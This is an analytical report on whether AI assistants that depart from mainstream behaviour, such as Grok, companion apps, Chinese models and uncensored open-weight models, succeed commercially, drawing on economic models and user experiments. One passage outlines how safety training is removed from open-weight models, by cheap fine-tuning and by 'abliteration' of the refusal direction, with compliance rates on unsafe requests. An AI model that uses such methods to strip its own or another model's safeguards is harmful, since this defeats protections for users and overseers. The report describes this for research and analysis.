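# AI Assistants Built to Differ from the Mainstream, and How They Fared Commercially

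## What sets these assistants apart and how their success is measured

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google are among the best known, and they behave much alike. They refuse certain content, avoid taking political sides and act as helpful tools. In this report, "mainstream defaults" means this shared behaviour.

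A differentiated assistant is one whose values or permitted behaviour depart from those defaults, by its maker's decision or by law. There are four types. The first consists of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and a few smaller assistants for conservatives. The second is companion apps, in which the user talks to a persistent character as a friend, partner or fictional figure. The third is Chinese models, whose makers work under legal limits on political speech. The fourth is uncensored models, which developers produce by altering a published model until it refuses far fewer requests.

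Value differentiation means competing on what an assistant will say, refuse or favour, rather than on price, quality or distribution. Whether the market rewards it involves two questions, whether the product found users and whether it found them because of its values. People often answer one with evidence about the other.

### Three requests

OpenAI publishes the conduct it wants from its models in a document called the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample answer to the question of whether the rich should pay more tax. The answer presents public revenue and fairness on one side and lost investment and capital flight on the other, without giving a verdict. Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude, which may discuss the arguments about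 abortion, for example, but by default keeps a "professional reticence" about its own opinions.

A chatbot's reluctance to answer political questions does not prove that it has no political lean. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times in fresh conversations and pressing for an answer up to five times. Most chatbots answered after being pressed once or twice, and the mainstream ones scored left of centre. Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. The researchers call such quizzes an imperfect proxy, since few people ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

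Grok is the best-known exception, but how much it differs is less clear than its reputation suggests. When a user asked in July 2025 for the biggest threat to Western civilization, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix by morning. The next day's version named low fertility. Brookings found that Grok had moved right on one quiz, but another still placed it among "establishment liberals". In a test of political even-handedness that Anthropic designed and ran, Grok 4 performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic is a competitor, but it has published the test for others to rerun.

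The smaller conservative assistants differ considerably. Arya, from the social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost everything and rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. Truth Search, on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on the two-dimensional quiz, probably because it runs on the general answer engine Perplexity. An assistant with a political label can be fairly ordinary, so it makes sense to check whether its values differ before asking whether that difference attracts customers.

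The tax question is less revealing for the other families. A companion character holds whatever opinions its author wrote for it. A Chinese assistant can discuss tax policy in general terms much as ChatGPT does, but it is constrained when the subject is the Chinese state. Removing a model's refusals to make it uncensored does not by itself give it new political views.

In OpenAI's sample case, a user requests a "steamy" story about two people having sex on a train, and ChatGPT should decline to write an explicit version and write a suggestive one instead. This default has been less stable than the political one. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that verified adults would soon get erotica (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). The company delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's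 *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). That September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the feature still had no launch date and the old restrictions remained.

Grok is more permissive with sexual content than ChatGPT, and TechSpot contrasted ChatGPT's caution with Grok's "Spicy mode". Uncensored models will generally write explicit stories. Some companion apps filter explicit scenes, while others charge for them. Chinese services refuse to produce explicit content because Chinese law bans pornography.

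Companion apps differ from mainstream assistants in how they handle emotional attachment as well as sex. When a user mentions feeling lonely tonight, OpenAI wants its assistant to reply warmly without deepening the user's attachment. Its listed violations include a reply that tells the user how special they are and how the assistant longs to hold them. Many companion apps offer more or less that kind of reply as their product.

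The last request is for the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI requires its models to give a direct account of the 1989 protests and massacre. A model violates this rule if it apologises and proposes another subject, or if it describes the square as a landmark and leaves out 1989. When DeepSeek's app, the Chinese assistant best known abroad, became popular in January 2025, it was apologising and proposing another subject. The two companies' assistants also differ in disclosure, because OpenAI's rules require a model to tell the user what kind of information is missing, and why, when local law forces it to leave something out. Grok, companion apps from outside China and uncensored versions of Western models answer the question much as ChatGPT does. Someone who uncensors a Chinese model may have to undo a learned version of events as well as a refusal.

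No family, then, departs from the defaults on all three requests. (OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, but the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to the rules described above.)

### Why they differ

Being different is a selling point for Grok and uncensored models. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to assistants he considers "woke", and publishers who put "uncensored" in a model's name are advertising its lack of refusals.

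Uncensored models depend on open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters that determine how a model responds. A fine-tune is a version made by training an existing model a little further, at a small fraction of the original cost. The study *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a large, 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another group used 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected. A different method, "abliteration", requires no retraining. It locates the internal direction that governs refusal and edits the weights to remove it. These changes are permanent and anyone can share the modified model, whereas jailbreaking uses a clever prompt to get an unaltered model to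 comply. The study also tested models with requests for things like election disinformation or criminal instructions, and found that unmodified models complied 19.2% of the time on average and modified ones 80.0%.

Companion apps differ from mainstream assistants because of what they are used for. A character who has no opinions, never flirts and keeps suggesting that the user phone a friend is poorly suited to playing a romantic partner or a villain. The maker of such an app may not object to mainstream defaults for spreadsheet work. It also does not need its own model, since Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude give it a persona and loosen some defaults, for instance to permit violence in fiction, within limits that Anthropic sets.

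Chinese models differ because the law requires them to. State content rules govern what public generative AI services in China may say, including on political subjects. The main text, the Interim Measures of 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power. A company that wants to serve the Chinese public must comply, regardless of what its staff think or its customers would prefer.

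A large number of users therefore bears on a different claim in each case. For Grok and uncensored models, the claim is that some people choose the product because of what it will say, and would choose it less often if it behaved like ChatGPT. If a companion app does well, that shows its behaviour suits people who want company or interactive fiction, but not whether anyone would want a temperamental assistant for tasks such as tax advice. For a Chinese model, uptake abroad can test whether silence about Tiananmen drives customers away, since nobody expects it to attract them.

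That last test is weaker than it looks. A programmer who uses DeepSeek only to debug code may never touch a restricted subject, so we can infer little from her continued use about how she would respond to the restrictions. The test hardly works within China, because every licensed rival operates under the same rules.

The families also overlap, as their history shows.

- November 2017: the San Francisco company Luka releases Replika, an early companion app.
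- September 2022: Character.AI opens its library of user-made characters to the public, two months before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Spring 2023: the weights of Meta's first Llama model leak, and fine-tunes with "uncensored" in their names soon follow.
- August 2023: China's Interim Measures take effect, and Baidu opens its Ernie Bot to the general public.
- November 2023: xAI announces Grok.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes the weights of its R1 model alongside a free app.
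- February 2025: Perplexity releases a fine-tune of R1 meant to answer the questions that Chinese rules close off.
- July 2025: xAI revises Grok's political answers and, the same month, adds animated companion characters to it.
- August 2025: Truth Social begins testing Truth Search.

### Ways of counting success

Companies publish the numbers that flatter them, and outside trackers estimate the rest.

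| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Sessions on a website | Use through phone apps or inside other products |
| Downloads | Copies of an app or model fetched | Whether anyone came back to it |
| Monthly active users | People or accounts that used a product at least once in a month, as its maker or a tracker defines it | The gap between one curious question and a daily habit |
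| Time spent | Minutes or messages per user | Value: a good factual answer is short, a romance is long |
| Paying subscribers | Accounts with a paid plan | Free users, and what else the plan includes |
| Revenue | Money coming in | The cost of earning it |
| Profit | What remains after computing, staff and marketing | Little in principle, but private companies seldom publish it |
| Survival | Whether the product still runs | Subsidy, which can keep a weak product alive for years |

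Conversion rate and run rate are both easy to misread. The conversion rate is the share of users who pay. It falls when publicity brings in curious users who don't subscribe, even if the number of subscribers holds steady. A run rate is the revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. A company that earned $10 million in December can announce a run rate of $120 million even if it earned far less that year. The difference matters for a product whose novelty may fade, because its recent revenue may not last.

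Downloads are an especially poor measure of how much uncensored models are used, but they are most of the available data. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* drew on Hugging Face, the main public library for model weights. The site reports downloads for each repository, which may hold several models, and publishes no count per user. Someone who runs a model on a fresh rented machine each morning may download it again every time. The count is hidden for some repositories. Downloads can also understate use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers. That matters more for ordinary open-weight models than for uncensored ones, since the study found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

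None of these measures shows whether a person uses only one assistant. Multi-homing, in which one person uses several assistants for different purposes, means that Grok can gain a user without ChatGPT losing one. A person may also use Claude for work and a companion app in the evening, and adding up monthly active users across products counts that person once for each product.

### Rival explanations

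The effect of a differentiated assistant's values on its success is the difference between how much people use it and how much they would have used the same product with mainstream defaults. Nobody can observe the second amount, so anyone who attributes a success or failure to the values has to check for other causes first.

Some assistants are bundled with another product, so their usage figures do not show how many people chose them separately. Grok comes with the social network X, and Truth Search with Truth Social. If a network with 200 million monthly users added an assistant and one in ten tried it out of curiosity, the assistant would have 20 million monthly active users, even if none of them had formed a view of its politics. Subscription figures are hard to interpret for the same reason if one payment also buys features of the network.

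Price can also attract users. DeepSeek's app is free, and a model run on one's own computer has no monthly fee, so some people who run an uncensored version may mainly want a free model.

Differences in model quality make it hard to tell whether an assistant failed or succeeded because of what sets it apart. In the Brookings test, Arya gave varying answers to 42.5% of the questions when they were repeated, and it sometimes garbled the reply "Strongly agree" into strings such as "agreeStrongly". Conservatives who pass over such a product may simply dislike bad software. Likewise, a Chinese model may gain users abroad simply because it codes well.

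The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of an assistant's values, because a controversial answer also draws attention to the assistant. Musk's public complaint about Grok reached people who had never used it. A spike in visits after a scandal could come from sympathisers, opponents or reporters.

Finally, an assistant may succeed partly because competitors are missing. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their assistants in mainland China, so the popularity of domestic ones there cannot show that users prefer them to ChatGPT. OpenAI's retreat from erotica likewise leaves companion apps and uncensored models with customers they might lose if ChatGPT, the largest assistant, offered it. A mainstream company could also compete with partisan assistants without launching a new product, through accommodation, in which an assistant shifts its answers towards the views it infers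 its user holds. OpenAI forbids the crude form, in which the assistant says it likes whichever president the user likes, but a subtle form would give users less reason to seek out a partisan assistant.

Uncensored models come closest to a fair comparison on these points, although they are also the family whose users nobody can count. The altered model and its original are usually both free and available from the same library. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reviews research that found little loss of general ability after the alteration, so refusals are nearly the only difference between the two.

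## What economic theory predicts for an assistant with unusual values

Economists distinguish differences in quality, which all buyers rank the same way, from differences that are a matter of taste. At the same price, everyone would take the assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but some people would take a blunt assistant and others a diplomatic one. Differences in values are mostly a matter of taste, and the standard theory of such differences began with a model of two shops on a street.

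### Crowding the centre and spreading out

In *Stability in Competition* (1929), Hotelling imagined customers spread evenly along a line, with two shops selling the same goods. Each customer pays the shop's price plus the cost of carrying the purchase home, and buys wherever the total is lower. A shop that raises its price slightly loses only the few customers who were nearly indifferent between the two, so both shops can make a profit. Hotelling then fixed one shop's location and asked where the other should go. The second shop does best very close to the first, on the side with more customers, because moving closer keeps everyone behind it and gains some of the customers in between.

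The line in Hotelling's model can represent any quality on which tastes vary. His own example was the sourness of cider, and he thought the same pull towards the middle made the Republican and Democratic platforms alike. A party can move towards its opponent without losing its most committed voters, since they still like the opponent less. Mainstream assistants' defaults fit this pattern, because an assistant that avoids taking sides is near the middle, and users at either end may complain but keep using it.

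The pull toward the middle weakens if customers buy less from shops that are farther away. A shop that moves away from its rival then sells more to the people behind it, which can make up for the customers it loses in the middle. Companion apps may work this way. Someone who wants a romantic partner to talk to might not accept ChatGPT as a substitute and might do without, so an app that serves this person takes little business from other assistants.

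Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that the original argument fails when the shops are close together. Either shop can then cut its price just enough to capture the whole market, so no pair of prices is stable. If the shops are placed symmetrically, stable prices exist only when neither shop is inside the middle half of the line. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, credit William Vickrey with noticing the problem independently in 1964.

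d'Aspremont and colleagues then changed one assumption, letting the cost of distance grow with its square. Stable prices now exist wherever the shops stand, and each shop does best at its own end of the line. Their formulas show why. On a line of length 1, with a cost of 1 times the squared distance, two shops at the quarter points each charge 0.50, serve half the customers and earn 0.25. If one shop moves to its end while the other stays, its share falls to about 46%, but its price rises to about 0.69 and its profit to about 0.32. The extra distance softens the price war by more than it costs in customers.

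Whether sellers offer similar or different products therefore depends partly on how they compete on price. Many assistants have a free version, and a company whose price is fixed at zero gains nothing from weaker price competition, so it has a stronger incentive to stay close to mainstream tastes. A company that charges its users has more reason to make its product different from its rivals'.

### Readers who like to be agreed with

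Newspapers are a close parallel, because they also sell information that can lean one way or another. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. The newspapers in the model never invent facts, but they choose which ones to print. When unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, for example, one paper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and another "Turnaround in Sight", each with an expert and a photograph that support it.

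Readers in the model also dislike blatant slant. Let d be what the facts show, b what the reader believes, f the weight the reader puts on confirmation and c the weight on avoiding slant. The report that pleases this reader most is

(f × b + c × d) / (f + c).

With equal weights, it lies halfway between the facts and the belief.

If all readers share a belief, a monopoly newspaper slants its reports towards that belief. Two competing papers choose the same slant but charge less. If readers disagree, a monopolist that wants to serve all of them aims at the average belief, whereas two competing papers split the market and take positions more extreme than their own readers' beliefs. When beliefs run from -1 to 1, the papers slant towards -1.5 and 1.5 because, as d'Aspremont and his co-authors explained, being further apart lets them charge more. A single owner of two papers would give them different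 slants to suit readers' tastes, but neither paper would be more extreme than the most extreme readers.

Applied to assistants, the model predicts that adding more companies won't remove a prejudice from the answers if users share it. It also predicts that when users are divided, a partisan assistant that charges for access could end up more partisan than its customers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested how closely real newspapers follow their readers. They identified phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said them 35 and 195 times. The researchers then counted such phrases in the news coverage of 433 American dailies and scored each paper by whether its language was closer to a Republican's or a Democrat's.

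For 290 of the newspapers, the researchers also had circulation by postal area, and they used political donations to estimate each area's politics. Within the same local market, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in Republican areas and left-leaning papers in Democratic ones. Across markets, readers' politics explained roughly 20% of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 20% probably understates readers' influence, since the researchers attributed about 63% of the variation in their index to measurement error. To check whether papers were shaping their readers rather than following them, they used church attendance to predict an area's politics and got a similar result.

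A newspaper that ignored its readers by moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose an estimated 18% of its variable profit (profit before fixed costs). The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true loss could be close to zero or about twice as large. The average newspaper was already near its most profitable slant.

This is fairly good evidence that people will pay for politics they agree with. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the study treats each newspaper as a local monopolist. An owner who gives an assistant his own politics might also lose more money than a newspaper owner who did the same, since users can open a rival assistant in seconds.

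### Where assistants differ from newspapers

Most requests to an assistant have nothing to do with politics. A conservative who wants help with a spreadsheet gains little from using a conservative assistant and may lose a lot if its formulas are wrong. For most requests, then, the distance between user and assistant on the line matters little, and quality matters more than it does for a newspaper's political coverage.

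A newspaper also prints the same edition for all its readers, while an assistant can answer each user differently. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects competition. In its model, companies' goals may differ from their users' goals, as when a drug manufacturer sponsors a diagnostic assistant that recommends the manufacturer's products. Each company commits to a way of answering, and each user then picks the assistant that leads to the best decisions.

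The result requires each user's interests to roughly match some positively weighted mix of what the market's companies want for that user. If this condition holds and companies can tailor their answers to each user, every user does about as well as they would with an assistant that fully shared their interests and knew everything the companies know. If each company must use the same policy for everyone, all users can get useless answers even when the condition holds, because a company may withhold information from all its users to stop some of them acting on it. Collina and colleagues tested the condition on survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. It held approximately, and better with more models, though some groups remained harder to serve.

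An earlier paper, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), contains the underlying argument for a single user. If every assistant served her badly, at least one company would gain by switching to the policy best for her. People may therefore be well served even if no company shares their values, which would leave less for a niche assistant to offer.

However, these users want accurate information and can judge who supplies it. If they wanted confirmation instead, like the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer, personalisation would slant each user's answers towards what that user already believes. A niche assistant loses its advantage in either case, but users end up better informed only in the first. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot that tended to side with its users still made their behaviour less polarised on average, so this kind of accommodation may be less divisive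 in practice than it sounds.

Assistants can also diverge without anyone planning it if companies train them on feedback from their own users. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new, politically divisive questions, depending on the model. In a smaller test, disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8% when both copies learned from the general population instead. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and real audiences are probably more mixed. Törnberg and colleagues also note that this divergence may never start if quality, price or convenience matter more than politics when people choose an assistant.

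### A worked example

In a simple model of how users weigh taste against quality, users are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 according to how they want an assistant to behave. A mainstream assistant sits at 1/2 and a niche one at 1. Both have the same price, and every user chooses one of them. A user loses t for each unit of distance between the behaviour they want and the behaviour they get. The mainstream assistant is also better at its job, by an amount worth D to every user.

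Take a user at position x, between 1/2 and 1. Leaving out whatever both assistants provide equally, the user gets:

- from the mainstream assistant, D - t(x - 1/2);
- from the niche assistant, -t(1 - x).

The user is indifferent when these are equal. Collecting the terms in x gives 2tx = D + 3t/2, so x = 3/4 + D/(2t). Everyone to the right of that point chooses the niche assistant, and its share is

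1 - x = 1/4 - D/(2t).

With t = 1 and no quality lead for the mainstream assistant, the niche assistant gets 25% of users. If the mainstream assistant leads by 0.2, the niche share falls to 15%. At a lead of 0.5 the share is zero, because even a user whose tastes match the niche assistant perfectly would be just as happy with the mainstream one.

Now let the mainstream assistant accommodate its users, so that its answers move halfway towards what each of them wants. Its cost of distance falls from t to t/2, while the niche assistant's stays the same. The indifferent user is now where D - (t/2)(x - 1/2) = -t(1 - x). This gives x = 5/6 + 2D/(3t), so the niche share is

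1/6 - 2D/(3t).

At t = 1 and D = 0.2, that is 0.167 - 0.133, or about 3.3%. The niche assistant has lost more than three-quarters of its users to accommodation, though neither product's quality has changed.

| Mainstream quality lead (t = 1) | Niche share | Niche share with accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 3.3% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

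The percentages assume that users are spread evenly along the line. The niche assistant does worse if most users cluster near the middle and better if opinion is polarised. For any given distribution of users, only the ratio of D to t matters. The more users care about the difference in values, the larger the quality lead a rival needs to eliminate a niche assistant.

*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) derives a similar condition in a different way. Two companies each choose one of two predictive models, and they choose different ones only if the gap in accuracy is at most a third of a measure of how much the models disagree. A slightly less accurate model can therefore still be worth choosing if it differs enough from the other.

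The quality lead, D, may be shrinking. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied usage on the OpenRouter marketplace and rankings on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, the group of models near the top became more crowded, and usage spread across more developers. If D is falling, niche assistants should find it easier to survive. But the study concerns skills such as coding and mathematics, and growing variety in the models people use doesn't have to reflect variety in values. In the researchers' theory, developers stay different because each is better at producing certain skills. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in one skill, and each invests only in the skill it is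 better at producing.

### What a small share can pay for

Whether a 3.3% share is a success depends on what the product cost to make. A company breaks even when its number of users times the yearly margin on each covers its fixed costs. If the market has 100 million users, each worth $10 a year after the cost of running the model, a 3.3% share brings in about $33 million a year toward those costs.

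A small company that fine-tunes an existing model and spends $5 million a year on staff and other fixed costs needs 0.5% of the market to cover them, while one that spends $500 million a year training its own frontier model needs 50%. In the example, the niche position never yields more than 25% of the market, even with no quality gap. These figures are invented, but the real contrast may be greater because developers can uncensor an open-weight model cheaply.

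A company that trains its own model therefore can't survive on a small group of users with unusual tastes unless those users pay a great deal or someone else covers the losses. Otherwise it has to win ordinary users on quality and price, which gives it a reason to behave more like its rivals.

Cheap entry also lets in competitors. If ten developers offer much the same uncensored model, they share the users at that end of the line, and none of them can charge much. Hotelling expected this kind of profit to decline as the number of sellers grew. A category of assistant can therefore be popular even if no developer makes money from it.

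Companies that build on another firm's model depend on that firm's prices. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which two companies fine-tune the same provider's model, and the provider sets the prices of fine-tuning and running it. When the two companies compete harder on quality, they buy more fine-tuning data and charge their customers more. A companion app that rents its model avoids the cost of training one, but its margin depends partly on the prices of a supplier that may also be a competitor.

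### Using two assistants, and copying the niche

The worked example unrealistically assumes each user chooses one assistant for everything. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) models the market as a separate contest for each task, where users weigh quality against price. Multi-homing lets an ordinary user choose by task, for example by taking a question about immigration to one assistant and a tax return to another.

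A niche assistant's prospects change considerably if users can choose an assistant for each request. Suppose one request in ten touches on values, with t = 1 for those requests and t = 0 for the rest, and the mainstream lead is 0.2 throughout. For someone who must pick a single assistant, t averages only 0.1, and at that level a lead of 0.2 leaves the niche assistant with no users. When users can choose for each request, 15% of them take their value-laden questions to the niche assistant, which gives it only 1.5% of all requests.

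Multi-homing, or using more than one assistant, helps a niche assistant exist but limits how much people use it. It also makes monthly active users a misleading measure. If people took one question in ten to the niche assistant, the share of people using it would be ten times its share of requests. Free products benefit most from multi-homing, because few people will pay for a second subscription that they need so rarely.

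Imitation is the more serious threat. Hotelling noted that one seller can occupy several points on the line by selling different articles. A mainstream company could do the same by adding a mode that behaves like the niche assistant. It would then match the niche assistant on taste and keep its lead in quality, so in the model the niche share falls to zero for any D above zero.

A company might still decide against adding the new mode because it could drive away existing users. At D = 0.2, the mode would win over the niche assistant's 15% of users, but if all users are equally valuable, adding it would be a mistake if the company lost more users than it gained from the 85% it already serves. A mode for explicit roleplay, for instance, could alarm schools and employers in a way that a more casual tone would not. The safest niches are therefore those that a large company finds embarrassing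 or legally risky to enter, while a product that is merely more casual than ChatGPT has much less protection.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

If an assistant's values are what attract its users, several things should follow.

- Its users should come mainly from the matching end of the line. If the users of a conservative assistant are no more conservative than those of ChatGPT, its politics probably don't explain its popularity.
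- Many of them should keep a mainstream assistant for ordinary work and turn to the niche one for requests where the difference shows. Heavy use for coding or homework would point to price or quality instead.
- Its share should fall when it drops behind on quality, and also when mainstream assistants accommodate more or relax the restriction it was built to avoid. If ChatGPT copied its main attraction and its users barely moved, something else, such as bundling or habit, would be holding them.
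- Cheap fine-tunes should survive on small audiences, while companies that train frontier models should seek ordinary users or rely on outside money. A company that covered its training costs from a small group with unusual tastes, at ordinary prices, would be a counterexample.
- Partisan assistants that charge should take more extreme positions than free ones of similar quality. If they don't, the newspaper model is a poor guide to this market.

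## Experiments on whether people choose assistants that share their views

If an assistant's values attract users, people choosing between two assistants that differ only in their politics should mostly pick the one closer to their own. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes an experiment close to this one, with two chatbots that checked political headlines.

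### A choice between two partisan bots

Both bots ran on GPT 5.1 and searched the web before they answered. The researchers gave one bot a left-leaning persona and let it search only left-leaning news sites, and gave the other a right-leaning persona and let it search only right-leaning ones. Each answer opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cited at least three sources. Both bots also had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes when they could, so they usually reached the correct verdict whichever persona they had.

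In the second of two studies, 293 US adults each chose one bot to check eight headlines. The menu described the bots by the outlets they used, without calling either one liberal or conservative. One list included The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones, and the other included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one.

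Liberals were therefore 53 percentage points more likely than conservatives to choose the left-leaning bot, a large difference for a short list of outlets to produce. But over a third of conservatives also chose that bot, and moderates did not split evenly, so politics can't be the whole explanation. Some people may have thought the outlets on the left-leaning list were more reliable. The left-leaning bot was slightly more accurate, correctly labelling 88% to 91% of true headlines compared with 80% to 86% for the other bot, but participants chose before seeing either bot work.

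Running both bots on the same model isolates politics well, but it also means the experiment can't show how much politics matters to people compared with anything else. Both bots were free, neither was visibly better, and participants couldn't ask for a neutral one. Someone with a faint preference for one bot would therefore have made the same choice as someone who strongly preferred it.

The first study gives some idea of what people gain from a like-minded bot, although its 412 participants did not choose which bot to use. Each rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, checked four with one bot and four with the other, and then rated them all again. When a bot correctly called a headline true, trust rose by 0.93 points on average, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. The bot's politics changed these effects very little. Trust in true headlines rose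 slightly more when the bot was built to share the participant's politics, but He and colleagues call that difference negligible.

The political distance between reader and bot had a clearer effect only for true headlines far from the reader's own politics. The regression implies that for a headline four steps away on a seven-point political scale, each further step between the reader and the bot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. For false headlines, the distance between reader and bot made no detectable difference. Conservatives could thus learn about as much from a bot that cited Mother Jones as from one that cited Breitbart, although most preferred the Breitbart bot when they had a choice.

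Participants also followed the bots' wrong verdicts. A mistaken verdict of "false" lowered trust in a true headline by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. In the previous section's model, a niche assistant loses users as its rival's quality lead grows, but only if users notice that lead. People who can't tell a wrong verdict from a right one may stay with a less accurate partisan fact-checker for some time, though they would notice a broken spreadsheet formula much sooner.

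### How Americans judge ordinary assistants

A larger study seems to point the other way. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans judge the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that participants compared anonymised answers in pairs and made 180,126 judgments. Grimmer told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that the researchers asked which answer was more biased, whether both or neither were, and in which direction.

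*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Participants saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's, a roughly fourfold difference. They judged OpenAI's o3 to favour the Democratic side on 27 questions and neither side on three. They judged Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to favour neither side on 21 questions, the Democratic side on six and the Republican side on three.

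Musk's company, xAI, had promised neutrality, but participants rated its models as more left-leaning than those of every company except OpenAI. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise with the models available by late summer 2025, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning. The answers didn't name the model, so Grok's reputation couldn't affect the ratings. Hall also notes that language models often disagree with people about which answers are slanted, which is a problem for the even-handedness tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models as judges.

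Hall concludes, partly from their ratings of quality, that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seem to prefer less slanted answers. Each party's supporters liked answers slanted their way better than other people did, but all three groups gave much higher ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted.

This pattern may be partly circular, because a reader who agrees with an answer may for that reason call it both unbiased and good. In the study, Republicans found more slant than Democrats in the same answers.

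The researchers also ran an experiment in which they told the models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers found them less slanted and trusted them more. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models again. However, most of the original answers leaned left, so making them neutral also moved them closer to Republicans' views. A Republican who wanted only agreement would have welcomed the change as much as one who valued neutrality. Researchers have to show people answers that take their own side to distinguish between these two motives.

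### Adding the neutral option

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They took 200 questions on 20 contested American issues from Reddit posts and collected five leading models' ordinary answers. They also had GPT 5.4 write three more answers to each question. Two each argued for one side, and the third gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. 7,434 Americans each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it or how. The researchers converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1.

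| Answer | Approval on the conservative side of an issue | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama's ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

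People liked their own side's answer best, which counts against Hall's conclusion. Of the eight answers, conservatives gave the conservative one the highest approval on 85% of issues, and liberals gave the liberal one the highest approval on 70%. The balanced answer came first on only 5% of issues for either group, and liberals also rated three of the ordinary answers slightly above it. Still, the balanced answer's average approval was only about 0.06 below that of the answer written for a group's own side. The gap almost vanished when people were asked whether an answer was fair.

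On some issues, people dislike hearing the other side at all, which the average does not show. Conservatives' approval dropped by 26% when they got the balanced answer on abortion instead of the conservative one, and liberals' approval dropped by 14% on moving money away from the police. "There are not two sides of this coin," one participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers. Fewer than 200 people rated each kind of answer on each issue, so the figures for single issues are less certain than the averages. Any market for partisan assistants is more likely to come from people who feel this way about several issues than from the average partisan.

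Replacing GPT's usual answer with one written for conservatives raises conservatives' approval by 0.14, while replacing it with one written for liberals raises liberals' approval by only 0.03. A balanced answer would raise conservatives' approval by 0.08, so OpenAI could close more than half of the 0.14 gap without taking a side. Grok had not closed it, since conservatives approved of its answers no more than GPT's and less than Claude's. On this evidence, conservatives who prefer Grok are probably responding to something other than its default answers, such as its reputation or its place on X.

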